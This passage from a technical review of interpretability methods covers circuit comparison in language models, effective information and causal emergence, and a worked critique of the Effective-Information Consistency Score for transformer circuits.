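The paper attributes the similar vectors to the averaging of features at each layer, which a rough calculation can check. If the two circuits have the same number of features at a layer, and all the features have equal length and are at right angles to one another, the cosine similarity of the averages equals the share of features in common. Based on the feature indices, this share is about 93% for toxicity and 77% for sycophancy. The measured similarity for toxicity is 0.90, no higher than the shared features alone would produce. For sycophancy it is 0.97, well above 0.77, so the features that differ probably point in similar directions.

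However, replacing only the contrasting prompts for sycophancy with a new sample of the same kind lowered the vectors' cosine similarity to 0.45 and the reduction in sycophancy from 0.070 to 0.014. The edges in these circuits are also based on features being active together, not on ablation. The seed test is therefore useful evidence for someone who wants a repeatable way to steer a model, but it doesn't show that two circuits compute the same thing.

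### The same heads with different signals

Two circuits can also contain the same components but use them differently. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* studies this with ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from one forward pass without patching. ACC++ splits an attention head's comparison of queries and keys into separate directions to find the signals that make the head attend where it does. Many of these signals have a short description in ordinary language.

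Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the circuits for individual IOI prompts formed clear clusters that depended on sentence structure in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They also found that heads received systematically different signals in different clusters, which they interpret as different ways of identifying the right name. In a comparison of four languages, the model reused many components, but the signals were often specific to a language. Circuits for related languages were more alike.

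Suppose an edge carries the name to avoid on one kind of prompt and the position to avoid on another. Edge overlap would miss this difference because the circuits for both kinds of prompt contain the edge. A transfer test would miss it too, because each circuit works on the other's prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that the ACC++ study didn't test transfer or functional equivalence. The different signals are better evidence of different computations than different edges would be, but they aren't conclusive, because two signals might encode the same information differently. Copying a signal from one cluster into the other would test this. If the head still attends to the right name, the two clusters can use each other's signals.

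### Do templates use different algorithms?

Wu and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from their two groups of agreement templates. They argue that models use redundant algorithms, like a program that checks which template it has received and then runs separate code for each. A person can solve all the templates with one procedure, so in their view a model that uses several has compressed the task poorly.

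Bayat Makou and colleagues object in general to inferring different algorithms from different edges. Their circuits for different word frequencies also looked specialised, but transfer tests showed that they mostly worked on one another's prompts.

The objection is right, but the frequency results don't refute Wu and colleagues. The lowest average overlap between frequency bands was 0.37, compared with almost zero between the template groups, and changing the words is a smaller change than rearranging the sentence. One functional result also supports Wu and colleagues. The circuit from one template failed to transfer to a prompt from the other group, where it reversed the model's preference, although this result involves a single pair of prompts.

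A model might use a single algorithm even if transfer consistently fails. The relevant noun is further from the verb in one group of templates than in the other. The model could follow the same procedure in both cases (find the noun, read whether it is singular or plural, choose the verb) but need extra heads to carry the information when the noun is further away. Whether that counts as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed the description is, so researchers should choose the level of detail before running the test.

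An experiment on the two agreement groups in GPT-2 small could settle most of the disagreement:

1. Search each group several times and keep the edges found in most searches, using circuits that are similar in size and faithful on new prompts from their own group.
2. Run each circuit on the other group's prompts, with only its selected edges kept clean.
3. Ablate each circuit in the full model and measure the damage to both groups, checking for backup heads that might hide it.
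4. Copy the singular or plural signal from a prompt in one group into a prompt in the other, before the model has chosen a verb.

If each circuit works on both groups, the circuits are interchangeable and Wu and colleagues' interpretation is wrong for this task. If each works only on its own group, and ablating it damages only that group, the circuits are separate routes. The swap in step 4 then shows whether they still represent number the same way. If a copied plural signal makes the other group's verb plural, the model probably reaches a common step by two routes. If it doesn't, but the same swap works within each group, the evidence for two algorithms is much stronger.

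## Effective information and what it measures

The tests described so far change part of a model and measure how much its output changes. Effective information (EI) measures the strength of a connection in bits. To calculate it, an experimenter sets a system's input at random and works out how much information the output gives about that input. EI comes from neuroscience, and EICS depends on it.

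### Randomising the input

Tononi and Sporns (2003), in *Measuring information integration*, wanted a measure of all the causal influence that one part of a network, A, has on another part, B. They replace A's outgoing signals with maximum-entropy noise, which makes every state of A equally likely, and measure B's response:

EI(A → B) = I(A; B), with A set at random

In *Measuring information integration*, EI includes both the direct effects of one part of a system on another and the effects that pass through the rest of the system. The EI between two attention heads would therefore include effects along every indirect path between them, unless the researcher blocks those paths.

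Randomising the input separates causes from correlations. Suppose two heads both detect the repeated "John" in an IOI prompt, but neither affects the other. Their mutual information over many prompts is high, but overwriting the first head's output with random values doesn't change the second, so the EI from the first to the second is zero.

Effective information (EI) also fixes the input distribution. When Mary became the more common answer, the mutual information of the model that is right 90% of the time fell from 0.53 to 0.21 bits. Its EI stayed at 0.53 bits because EI always uses an even split of inputs.

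*On the information-theoretic structure of distributed measurements* (Balduzzi, 2011) treats any system as a measuring device and effective information (EI) as the precision of its measurements. If a reading narrows 16 equally likely inputs down to 4, it supplies log₂(16/4) = 2 bits. Balduzzi uses a uniform distribution over the inputs because it requires knowing only how many there are.

### Determinism and degeneracy

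Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, applied EI to whole systems that move from one state to the next. For a system with n states, EI splits into two terms:

EI = determinism − degeneracy

determinism = log₂ n − average entropy of the next state, given the current one

degeneracy = log₂ n − entropy of the next state overall

Noise lowers determinism because one state can then lead to several others. Degeneracy rises when several states lead to the same one. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) describes degeneracy as the information about the past that is lost when causal paths merge.

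In one system with four states, states 1 to 3 are each equally likely to lead to state 1, 2 or 3, and state 4 always leads to itself. The next state has an entropy of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits from any of the first three states and 0 bits from state 4. The average over the four states is 0.75 · 1.58 = 1.19 bits. All four next states are equally likely overall, so their entropy is 2 bits, and the EI is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

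| System | Determinism | Degeneracy | EI |
|---|---|---|---|
| States 1–3 move at random among themselves, 4 stays put | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| States 1–3 all move to state 1, 4 stays put | 2.00 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Every state stays put | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |

The first two systems have the same EI for different reasons. The first is noisy. The second is perfectly predictable, but three of its states lead to the same next state, so that next state isn't enough to identify the previous one. A paper that reports only the EI leaves out this difference.

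### Causal emergence

Grouping states 1 to 3 into a single state A and renaming state 4 as B gives a two-state system in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. This system has an EI of 1 bit, more than the 0.81 bits of the four-state system. Hoel and colleagues call such an increase causal emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, measures it as the EI of the coarse description minus the EI of the fine one, which is 0.19 bits here.

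The increase is possible because EI combines two factors:

EI = effectiveness · log₂ n

Effectiveness is a system's EI divided by its maximum possible EI. Grouping lowers the maximum from 2 bits to 1 but raises effectiveness from 0.41 to 1.

Grouping can raise or lower EI. For a network of four binary variables with an EI of 1.15 bits, *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* gives one grouping that raises the EI to 1.55 bits and another that lowers it to 0.18 bits.

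The size of the gain also depends on how finely we initially describe the system. Suppose we split the wandering part into more and more interchangeable states and leave everything else unchanged.

| Number of states | EI, ungrouped | EI, grouped | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |

In all three systems, one state stays fixed and the others move randomly among themselves. The ungrouped EI falls because a uniform intervention puts the system in the fixed state in only one of n trials, so few trials reveal the only distinction that matters, which is between that state and the rest. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) also notes that a coarse description can keep its EI while the underlying system's EI becomes vanishingly small.

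### Does grouping create the gain?

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objects to how the comparison sets the inputs. He argues in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* that the probabilities of the coarse states should follow from those of the fine states. The four-state example shows that the result of the comparison depends heavily on this choice.

| Weights on states 1, 2, 3, 4 | Weights on A, B | Information, four states | Information, two states |
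|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 3/4, 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Within each row, grouping the states doesn't change the information. Grouping can never increase it as long as the weights match, because summarising a system's input and output cannot make one more informative about the other. This theorem is called the data processing inequality. Causal emergence appears only when we compare the four-state figure in the first row with the two-state figure in the second.

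Hoel (2025) defends using a separate uniform distribution at each scale in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He argues that measuring how strongly a light switch controls a bulb would otherwise mean weighting by the number of atoms in each. That is a fair argument about which experiment suits a question about switches, but the gain then comes from running a different experiment, which a researcher could also run on the fine states. In a neural network, where the researcher can set activations at will, the 1 bit is available without grouping.

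*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) acknowledges that EI shows no overall gain under the observed distribution, but reports gains for individual transitions and for other measures of causation. *Consilience in Causation*, a later version of that analysis, finds gains in over a dozen measures, with EI the most conservative. This is weaker support than a dozen independent confirmations because, as Hoel stresses, the measures all combine the same two quantities, how reliably a cause produces its effect and how far the effect depends on that cause.

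#### The 2025 revision

Hoel's revised theory drops the factor log₂ n and looks for gains in effectiveness, or in a related score based on those two ingredients. One of his reasons is a case that EI misses. Eight states form two blocks of four, and each state moves at random within its block. The EI is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, and it is still 1 bit after we group each block into one state. Effectiveness rises from 1/3 to 1. (*Flickering Emergences* also defines emergence as a rise in effectiveness, so a reader should check which quantity a paper compares.)

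Hoel adds that the revised theory yields gains even when both scales use the observed distribution, which would answer Aaronson. For effectiveness, though, the gain comes from dividing mutual information by log₂ n. In the first row of the table above, mutual information is 0.81 at both scales, but the divisor is 2 for four states and 1 for two, so effectiveness rises from 0.41 to 0.81.

Effectiveness can be higher for a description that carries less information. Hoel gradually raises the probability that each state in his two blocks stays the same. Halfway through, each state stays the same with probability 0.625 and moves to each of the other three states in its block with probability 0.125. Grouping the eight states into the two blocks then lowers EI from 1.45 bits to 1 bit but raises effectiveness from 0.48 to 1. A gain in effectiveness therefore shows that a description is less noisy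 and less redundant for its size, but not that it captures more of what the system does.

#### Grouping states that behave differently

States 1 to 3 are interchangeable, so an experimenter can use any of them to put the system in state A. If they had different effects, "set the system to A" would have no single effect. *When the map is better than the territory* explains that an intervention on a group is an average over interventions on its members. That average may not match the effect of intervening on any one member. Hoel discards groupings that fail to reproduce the underlying dynamics.

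According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work by other researchers also requires the coarse states to predict the fine ones to a set accuracy. Our example would fail a strict version of this test, because knowing that the system is in A leaves 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which of the three fine states it occupies.

### Continuous activations

A transformer's activations are continuous, and there is no uniform distribution over an unbounded range. The usual substitute is a Gaussian, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. Take a linear system with added noise:

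y = Ax + noise

Here x is the random input, with the same variance in every direction, and A is a matrix. The output varies because of both the input and the noise, and once x is known only the noise is left. Subtracting the two entropies gives

EI = ½ log det(I + α AᵀA)

where I is the identity matrix and α is the variance of the input divided by the variance of the noise. The determinant turns into a sum over the gains of the system, which are the factors sᵢ by which A stretches the input along its main directions (its singular values):

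EI = ½ Σ log(1 + α sᵢ²)

Base-2 logarithms give bits. Krasnovsky, who uses this formula in EICS with a Jacobian as A, works in nats.

The table gives the EI in bits of three systems under three choices of α.

| α | One gain of 1 | Two gains of 1 | One gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.66 |
| 7 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 6.66 | 4.91 |

For a single gain of 1, the EI rises from 0.5 to 3.3 bits as α increases, although the system does not change. The choice of α also affects which system has the higher EI. One strong channel has a higher EI than two weak ones below α = 7, and the order reverses above it. This happens because EI is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared gains when α is small, but depends mostly on the number of open channels when α is large. Anyone comparing two circuits by EI should therefore check that the ranking holds over a range of α.

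An ordinary forward pass in a transformer adds no noise, so the right α cannot be measured, and the analyst has to assume both the noise and the size of the intervention. Without noise, α is infinite, and so is the EI of every connection with a non-zero gain.

EI also depends on the scale at which a network stores its activations. Suppose a network stored an activation at ten times its present size and the next component divided it by ten. The model would compute the same function, but that component's gain would fall from 1 to 0.1 and its EI, at α = 1, from 0.5 to 0.007 bits.

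### Effective information in neural networks

Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel (2020), in *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, measured effective information (EI) in small networks during training. They set all the neurons in one layer to independent random values, sorted the activations into bins, and calculated the mutual information between that layer and the next. For a single connection into a sigmoid neuron, EI peaked at a weight of about 2.7. Larger weights transmitted less information because they saturate the neuron, so the connections with the largest weights are not necessarily the most informative.

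Mattsson and colleagues trained networks to classify iris flowers and handwritten digits, with three runs each. EI changed most when the training error was falling fastest and levelled off once the networks began to overfit. These visual comparisons of curves show that EI responds to learning, but not that it identifies which parts of a network produce a behaviour.

Estimating EI this way takes a lot of computation, so Mattsson and colleagues shrank the images to 5 × 5 pixels and used hidden layers of six neurons. With eight bins per neuron, such a layer has 8⁶ = 262,144 joint states, and the estimates took about 10 million random samples to converge. A single attention head in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers per token, or more than 10⁵⁷ joint states with the same bins. The Gaussian formula avoids this sampling but treats the network as linear.

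*On Causal Inference for Data-free Structured Pruning* (2021) intervenes with Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise, on the grounds that Gaussian noise more closely resembles real data. It injects the noise only at the network's input, lets it propagate, and uses the resulting information scores to choose which neurons to remove.

The choice of noise is especially important for a circuit claim, which concerns one task and its prompts. EI measures what a connection could transmit, so an edge that can transmit 16 distinct values has an EI of 4 bits, even if the task uses only two of those values and the edge carries at most 1 bit on it. Independent noise in every neuron also produces combinations of activations that no text would produce, a weakness it shares with zero ablation.

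### The whole and the sum of its parts

Mattsson and colleagues also compared the EI of a whole layer with the sum of the mutual information across its individual connections. Simple systems of random bits illustrate what the difference measures.

| System | Whole | Sum of connections | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One output, the XOR of two inputs | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Two outputs that copy the same input | 1 | 2 | −1 |
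| Both of the above, side by side | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In an XOR, neither input alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it, so the information in the whole exceeds the sum of the information in its parts. When a system has two copies of one bit, the sum counts that bit twice, so the whole minus the sum is negative. In the third system these two effects cancel, so a difference of zero does not show that the connections work independently.

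Partial information decomposition separates the effects that cancel here. It splits the information that several sources, such as the outputs of several heads, jointly carry about a target into redundant information (available from more than one source), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from a combination). Two copies of a signal are fully redundant, and the two inputs of an XOR are fully synergistic.

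*Reconciling emergences* (2020) builds a theory of causal emergence on this method and acknowledges two difficulties with it. The decomposition doesn't prescribe how to calculate each part, and researchers have proposed several formulas, so two analyses of the same data can give different results. The number of parts also grows faster than exponentially with the number of sources. Two sources give 4 parts, three give 18, four give 166 and five give 7,579, which makes a full decomposition of the 26 IOI heads infeasible. *Reconciling emergences* therefore combines the parts into a few larger groups.

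Hoel objects that such methods rely on mutual information in observed data, which depends on how varied the data are as well as on what causes what. A researcher could avoid this by randomising the sources independently before measuring, but that would also remove the correlations between heads that make their information redundant on real prompts.

### Finding circuits with an information bottleneck

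Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, use information measures to find a circuit in the first place. Their method mixes every component's activation h with Gaussian noise, whose mean and variance match the component's activations over a batch of prompts:

noised activation = w · h + (1 − w) · noise

Training adjusts the weights w of all components together to minimise

D(model‖noised model) + β · (information kept)

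The first term is the KL divergence between the two outputs, and β sets the weight of the second term, which penalises the information that components let through. The components with the highest w form the circuit. The search doesn't need corrupted prompts, although Bian and colleagues use them to evaluate the result.

Mutual information in a large model is too hard to compute directly, so the method optimises bounds on it. For a single component, the bound averages 0.44 nats at w = 0.5 and 2.2 nats at w = 0.9, and it is infinite at w = 1, where no noise remains. When adding up the components, the paper mistakenly replaces a sum of logarithms with the logarithm of a sum. The sum as printed is negative, so its logarithm is undefined, and the code presumably computes something else. The experiments can still show whether the ranking of components is useful, but the weights are not reliable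 measurements in bits.

In GPT-2 small, the method's edge circuits outperformed those from ACDC and EAP on IOI and Greater-Than. Its circuits of whole heads did well on IOI, but those with few heads did worse than ACDC's on Greater-Than. Most of the benefit seems to come from matching the model's output. On IOI, the method was only slightly worse at recovering the known circuit without the information penalty, but much worse without the KL term.

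The method also takes much more compute than EAP, because Bian and colleagues trained for 1,300 epochs to select heads and 3,000 to select edges. They still scaled it to GPT-2 XL, where its circuits of 30,000 to 70,000 edges (out of 2.2 million) had a higher logit difference on IOI than EAP's.

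## Computing the Effective-Information Consistency Score

Effective information (EI) measures how much information a connection could transmit. Krasnovsky's Effective-Information Consistency Score (EICS) uses EI to score a known circuit while it processes a single prompt. The score combines two measurements. One checks whether the components' activations fit together, and the other compares the EI of the whole circuit with the sum over its components. Krasnovsky interprets a high score as a sign that the circuit behaves coherently and is therefore probably trustworthy.

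EICS is attractive mainly because it needs no corrupted prompt and no dataset to resample. It could also reveal differences that don't appear in the model's output. Suppose GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a probability of 0.7 on two IOI passages. On one, the S-inhibition heads send a clear signal to avoid "John". On the other, that signal is weak and the model favours "Mary" only because an extra sentence mentions her. Only a score computed from the activations could distinguish the two cases.

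### Jacobians

A derivative measures how fast one number changes with another. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives for several outputs and several inputs. Take a component that reads x and y and writes two numbers:

p = x · y

q = x + 3y

| | Per unit change in x | Per unit change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Change in p | y | x |
| Change in q | 1 | 3 |

At x = 2 and y = 5, the rows of the Jacobian are (5, 2) and (1, 3). If x rises by 0.01 and y by 0.02, the predicted rise in p is 5 · 0.01 + 2 · 0.02 = 0.09, and the true rise is 0.0902. The predicted rise in q is 0.07, which is exact.

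EICS also multiplies the Jacobian by the activations themselves to predict the outputs. This gives 5 · 2 + 2 · 5 = 20 for p and 2 + 3 · 5 = 17 for q. The actual values are 10 and 17, so the prediction is right for q, which is a weighted sum of the inputs, and wrong for p, which is a product. EICS treats a gap between the predicted and actual values as inconsistency.

### Cellular sheaves

The framework for adding up these gaps comes from topology. *Neural Networks as Local-to-Global Computations* (Bosca and Ghrist, 2026) defines a cellular sheaf as a structure that assigns a space of possible values to every node and edge of a graph, and a linear map from each node to each edge it touches. To test an edge, we apply the maps to the values at its two ends and subtract the results. If the difference is zero on every edge, the node values form a global section, meaning they all agree.

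For example, three people record the length of the same table in metres, centimetres and millimetres. The map from the first person to the second multiplies by 100, and the map from the second to the third multiplies by 10. If they record 2, 200 and 2,000, the values agree on both edges. If they record 2, 210 and 2,100, the values disagree by 10 on the first edge and agree on the second, so the test also shows where the problem is.

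In EICS, the value at each node is the component's activation a, and the map along an edge from u to v is the Jacobian J. The receiving component's activation stays as it is:

disagreement(u → v) = J(u → v) · a(u) − a(v)

EICS needs only the size of the disagreements on one prompt, so a researcher can compute it as a sum of squared prediction errors. *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning* (Grant and Wang, 2026) uses two tools from sheaf theory that EICS does not need. These are H⁰, the space of all global sections, and H¹, which describes patterns of disagreement that no choice of node values could produce.

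Grant and Wang's work is also a useful caution about the terminology. They build a graph whose nodes hold the activations for different sentences and whose edges connect paraphrases. They prove that when every node uses the same map, their construction reduces to an ordinary covariance matrix of the differences between paraphrases. Their method beat an existing one at retrieving facts across paraphrases by an average of 17.1 percentage points over eight models, but most of that gain remained with random maps. The same control for EICS would replace the Jacobians with random matrices of equal size and check whether the score becomes less useful.

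### The algorithm

The calculation has five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the activation a(v) of every component v in the circuit.
2. Compute the Jacobian of every edge at those activations.
3. Compute the sheaf inconsistency S from the disagreements.
4. Compute the emergence term E from the effective information of the whole circuit and of each component.
5. Divide E by 1 + S.

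The sheaf inconsistency is the total disagreement relative to the size of the activations:

S = √( Σ over edges ‖J(u → v) · a(u) − a(v)‖² ) / √( Σ over components ‖a(v)‖² )

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. S is 0 when every prediction is exact. Multiplying all activations and all disagreements by the same factor leaves S unchanged.

For the emergence term, EICS uses the Gaussian formula for EI with a Jacobian in place of the matrix:

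EI(J) = ½ log det(I + α JᵀJ)

It applies this formula to the Jacobian from the circuit's input to its output, and to the Jacobian of each component. The difference is

E = max(0, EI(whole circuit) − Σ EI(component)) / N

where N is a reference amount of EI that makes the result independent of units. The final score is

EICS = E / (1 + S)

Krasnovsky calls the EI part a proxy because it is computed without intervening on the model. The formula gives the information that random changes would transmit if the circuit responded to them as linearly as it does to tiny ones. The EI part subtracts the sum of the parts from the whole, whereas Hoel's causal emergence compares a coarse description of a system with a fine one. The subtraction is closer to what Mattsson and colleagues did with layers and their connections.

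### A worked score

An invented circuit has three components, A, B and C, in a chain. Each writes a single number. On the current prompt, A writes 2, and the other two compute

B = 4A − 3 = 5

C = 2B + 4 = 14

The Jacobians are the slopes, 4 and 2.

| Edge | Predicted | Actual | Disagreement | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B | 4 · 2 = 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| B → C | 2 · 5 = 10 | 14 | −4 | 16 |

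The inconsistency is therefore

S = √(9 + 16) / √(4 + 25 + 196) = 5 / 15 = 0.33

For the emergence term, let α be 0.125 and treat A as the circuit's input, so that only B and C count as parts. The slope from A to C is 4 · 2 = 8. With natural logarithms, the EI of the whole is ½ log(1 + 0.125 · 64) = 1.10 nats. B has 0.55 nats and C has 0.20. If N is the EI of the whole circuit, which keeps E between 0 and 1, then

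E = (1.10 − 0.55 − 0.20) / 1.10 = 0.32

EICS = 0.32 / 1.33 = 0.24

The inconsistency in this example comes entirely from the constants −3 and +4, because a Jacobian doesn't include constants. Bosca and Ghrist avoid this in their sheaf for simple feedforward networks by giving every intermediate quantity its own node and treating the constants as fixed inputs. They prove that an ordinary forward pass then produces no disagreement on any edge. In EICS, the disagreement measures whatever the linearised edges leave out, which can be constants, curvature or the contributions of other components.

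### Choosing α

The emergence term depends heavily on α, the assumed ratio of input variance to noise variance. The next table uses the activations and Jacobians from the worked example.

| α | EI of the whole | Sum over components | E | EICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.125 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 2.09 | 2.22 | 0 | 0 |

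The score falls from 0.47 to 0 although the circuit does the same thing in every row. A single value of EICS therefore means little without its α. Researchers should choose α before looking at the scores, keep it the same for all the prompts they compare, and repeat the comparison at other values. The same applies to N, because changing this reference amount would also change E.

### Reporting the two parts separately

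A single number can hide very different situations. In these four invented cases, the whole circuit has an EI of 2 nats.

| Prompt | Whole minus parts, in nats | E | S | EICS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | −4.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 0 |

Prompts 1 and 2 get the same score, although the activations on prompt 2 disagree five times as much. Prompts 3 and 4 both score 0 because the formula replaces negative differences with zero, which leaves S with no effect. On prompt 3 the circuit is close to a positive score and its activations agree well, while on prompt 4 neither is true.

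A paper that uses EICS should therefore report S, the difference in nats before it is clipped at zero, α, N, and the disagreement on each edge. In the worked example, the edge from B to C accounts for 16 of the 25 units of squared disagreement, so it is the first edge to check. Bosca and Ghrist recommend a similar breakdown by layer and type of operation as a diagnostic for trained networks.

### Exact and fast modes

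Computing EICS takes only one forward pass, but the derivatives require extra computation. Krasnovsky gives guidance on this overhead for a fast mode and an exact mode.

A rough count for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shows what computing full Jacobians would cost. An attention head produces 64 numbers per token, so its full Jacobian takes 64 backward passes through that head. One head does about 1/430 of the arithmetic in the model's layers, which makes the cost for 26 heads

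26 · 64 / 430 = 3.9 forward passes

If the circuit's output also has 64 numbers, the Jacobian of the whole circuit roughly doubles the total, to about 8. This total applies if each head matters at only one token position. Covering all 14 positions of the prompt about Mary and John could take up to 14 times as much computation.

Much of this cost is avoidable because the sheaf inconsistency doesn't require a full Jacobian. It needs only the product J · a, which automatic differentiation software can compute in one pass without writing out the matrix. The EI is harder to shorten, since the determinant depends on every gain of the matrix. When α is small, one shortcut is

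EI ≈ ½ α · (sum of the squared gains)

A researcher can estimate that sum by multiplying the Jacobian by a few random vectors and averaging the squared lengths of the results. This shortcut is inaccurate for larger α. For component B in the worked example, it gives 1.00 nats instead of 0.55. Researchers using a fast mode should compare it with the exact one on a sample of prompts, because errors in the components' EI can change whether E is positive or zero.

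### What the spectral gap adds

Inconsistency measures how much neighbouring activations disagree, but not how much they would have to change to agree. A stability bound connects the two. Let δ be the matrix that turns the activations into disagreements, and let λ be the smallest positive eigenvalue of δᵀδ, which mathematicians call the sheaf Laplacian. Then

distance to the nearest global section ≤ (total disagreement) / √λ

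The eigenvalue λ is the spectral gap. In the worked example, δ has the rows (4, −1, 0) and (0, 2, −1), and λ is 4.68. The total disagreement is 5, so the activations are at most 5 / √4.68 = 2.31 from the nearest activations that agree. Those are about 1.65, 6.62 and 13.23, at a distance of 1.82, which is within the bound.

The gap matters more in a long circuit. In a chain of three components where every slope is 1, λ is also 1, and the distance is at most the total disagreement. In a chain of 12 such components, λ falls to 0.068 and the bound grows to 3.8 times the total disagreement. The same S is less reassuring in the longer circuit because small disagreements between neighbours can add up along the chain.

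A small λ doesn't show that a transformer circuit has a bottleneck, where only a few edges connect two large parts. A small spectral gap does indicate a bottleneck in an ordinary graph, but *A Bochner Weitzenböck Decomposition for Cellular Sheaf Laplacians* (2026) points out that results of this kind exist for sheaf Laplacians only in special cases.

### From distributed systems to transformers

EICS adapts a proposal made six months earlier in *Sheaf-Theoretic Causal Emergence for Resilience Analysis in Distributed Systems* (Krasnovsky, 2025). Krasnovsky wanted to identify which groups of nodes in networks such as cloud services and power grids keep working together when parts of the system fail.

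| | Distributed systems, March 2025 | Transformer circuits, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Services, neurons, power stations | Attention heads and MLP blocks |
| Test on an edge | Map both ends into a space for the edge's own data and compare | Predict the receiving activation with a Jacobian |
| EI | Intervene, simulate the outcome, estimate mutual information | Apply the Gaussian formula |
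| The whole | A group of nodes that the analyst searches for | A circuit that others have found |
| Result | EI of the grouped system minus EI of the original | E / (1 + S) |

The earlier framework requires the simulated system to always move from one consistent state to another, whereas EICS measures how consistent a circuit is. The earlier measure of EI is closer to the original definition because it uses real interventions, but the number of possible interventions grows exponentially with the size of the system, which Krasnovsky identifies as a major challenge. The Gaussian formula avoids this problem by assuming that the circuit is linear.

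Starting from a known circuit also avoids a problem in the older proposal, which selects the group of nodes with the largest sum of pairwise EI. Since EI is never negative, adding a node can't lower the sum, so the rule as printed can always choose the entire system. The rule would need a limit on the group's size or a penalty for extra nodes. The older paper contains no experiments, only a plan to test the idea on a simulated set of cloud services.

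EICS appeared in the *Russian Digital Libraries Journal* in December 2025. The journal's abstract describes the same two parts, two modes and check on a toy example as the September version. It omits the earlier statement that tests on language models would come later, and it doesn't mention any such tests. The English abstract calls a coherent circuit "likely trustworthy", while the Russian one makes the slightly stronger claim that the circuit's state can be considered correct.

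## Checking the score on circuits small enough to solve by hand

Arithmetic can settle some questions about EICS even without tests on language models. In a circuit of two or three numbers, we know whether anything is wrong, so we know roughly what the score should be. The calculations below are independent of Krasnovsky's paper, except for one that examines a simulation from it.

The calculations use natural logarithms and the following reading of the definition. A component's Jacobian covers all its inputs from inside the circuit, and the map along an edge is the part of that Jacobian for one input. N, the reference amount of EI, is the EI of the whole circuit.

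### A component with two inputs

Components A and B both have the value 1, and C adds half of each:

C = 0.5A + 0.5B = 1

Every component does exactly what its weights prescribe, so the inconsistency S should be 0. But the edge from A predicts 0.5 for C, and so does the edge from B. Each prediction is 0.5 too low, which gives

S = √(0.25 + 0.25) / √(1 + 1 + 1) = 0.41

(If the denominator counts an activation once for every edge it touches, S is 0.35.)

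The shortfall on A's edge is exactly what B contributed, and the shortfall on B's edge is what A contributed. EICS compares each input's contribution with the whole of C, so any component that combines several inputs looks inconsistent. The error grows with the number of inputs. If n components of value 1 feed C with weights of 1/n, the results are:

| Inputs to C | S | EICS as a share of E |
|---|---|---|
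| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 71% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 54% |

A circuit with ten inputs to one component therefore loses almost half its score even when nothing is wrong with it. Comparing S between two circuits may show little more than which one has more edges per component. S can also change between prompts for no good reason. For example, if A is 2 and B is 0, C is still 1, but S rises to 0.45.

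The obvious repair is to add up the incoming predictions before comparing them with the component:

disagreement(v) = Σ J(u → v) · a(u) − a(v)

For C this is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Attribution graphs already work this way. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the input to each feature, before its activation threshold, is the sum of its incoming edges. The graphs also have error nodes for whatever the learned features fail to reproduce, so nothing is missing from the sum.

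A circuit leaves out most of the model, so its sums usually will not match. Any mismatch left after the repair comes from inputs outside the circuit, constants or curvature.

These sources can cancel each other out. Suppose a component squares its total input, which is the sum of 1 from the circuit, 0.5 from other components and a constant of 0.5. The total is 2, so the output and the slope at that point are both 4.

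| Source | Disagreement |
|---|---|
| Inputs from outside the circuit | −4 · 0.5 = −2 |
| Constant | −4 · 0.5 = −2 |
| Curvature | 4 · 2 − 4 = +4 |
| Total | 0 |

The circuit appears to explain the component perfectly, although it supplies only half of the input.

### Layer normalisation

Adding up the edges works in GPT-2 only with a further change. Before a head or MLP block reads the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the stream's values at each position and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the stream doubles both the values and their standard deviation, so the result stays the same. A small step along the stream therefore has no effect, so the Jacobian of layer normalisation multiplied by the stream is zero.

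We can check this on a stream of two numbers, with a simplified normalisation that divides the vector by its length without subtracting the mean. One component writes (3, 0) and another writes (0, 4), so the stream is their sum, (3, 4). Its length is 5, and the normalised result is (0.6, 0.8). The Jacobian of the normalisation at (3, 4) has the rows (0.128, −0.096) and (−0.096, 0.072).

| | Ordinary Jacobian | Divisor held at 5 |
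|---|---|---|
| From (3, 0) | (0.384, −0.288) | (0.6, 0) |
| From (0, 4) | (−0.384, 0.288) | (0, 0.8) |
| Sum | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Actual result | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

*Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization* (2019) gives the Jacobian with the mean included:

J = (1/σ) · (I − yyᵀ/H − 11ᵀ/H)

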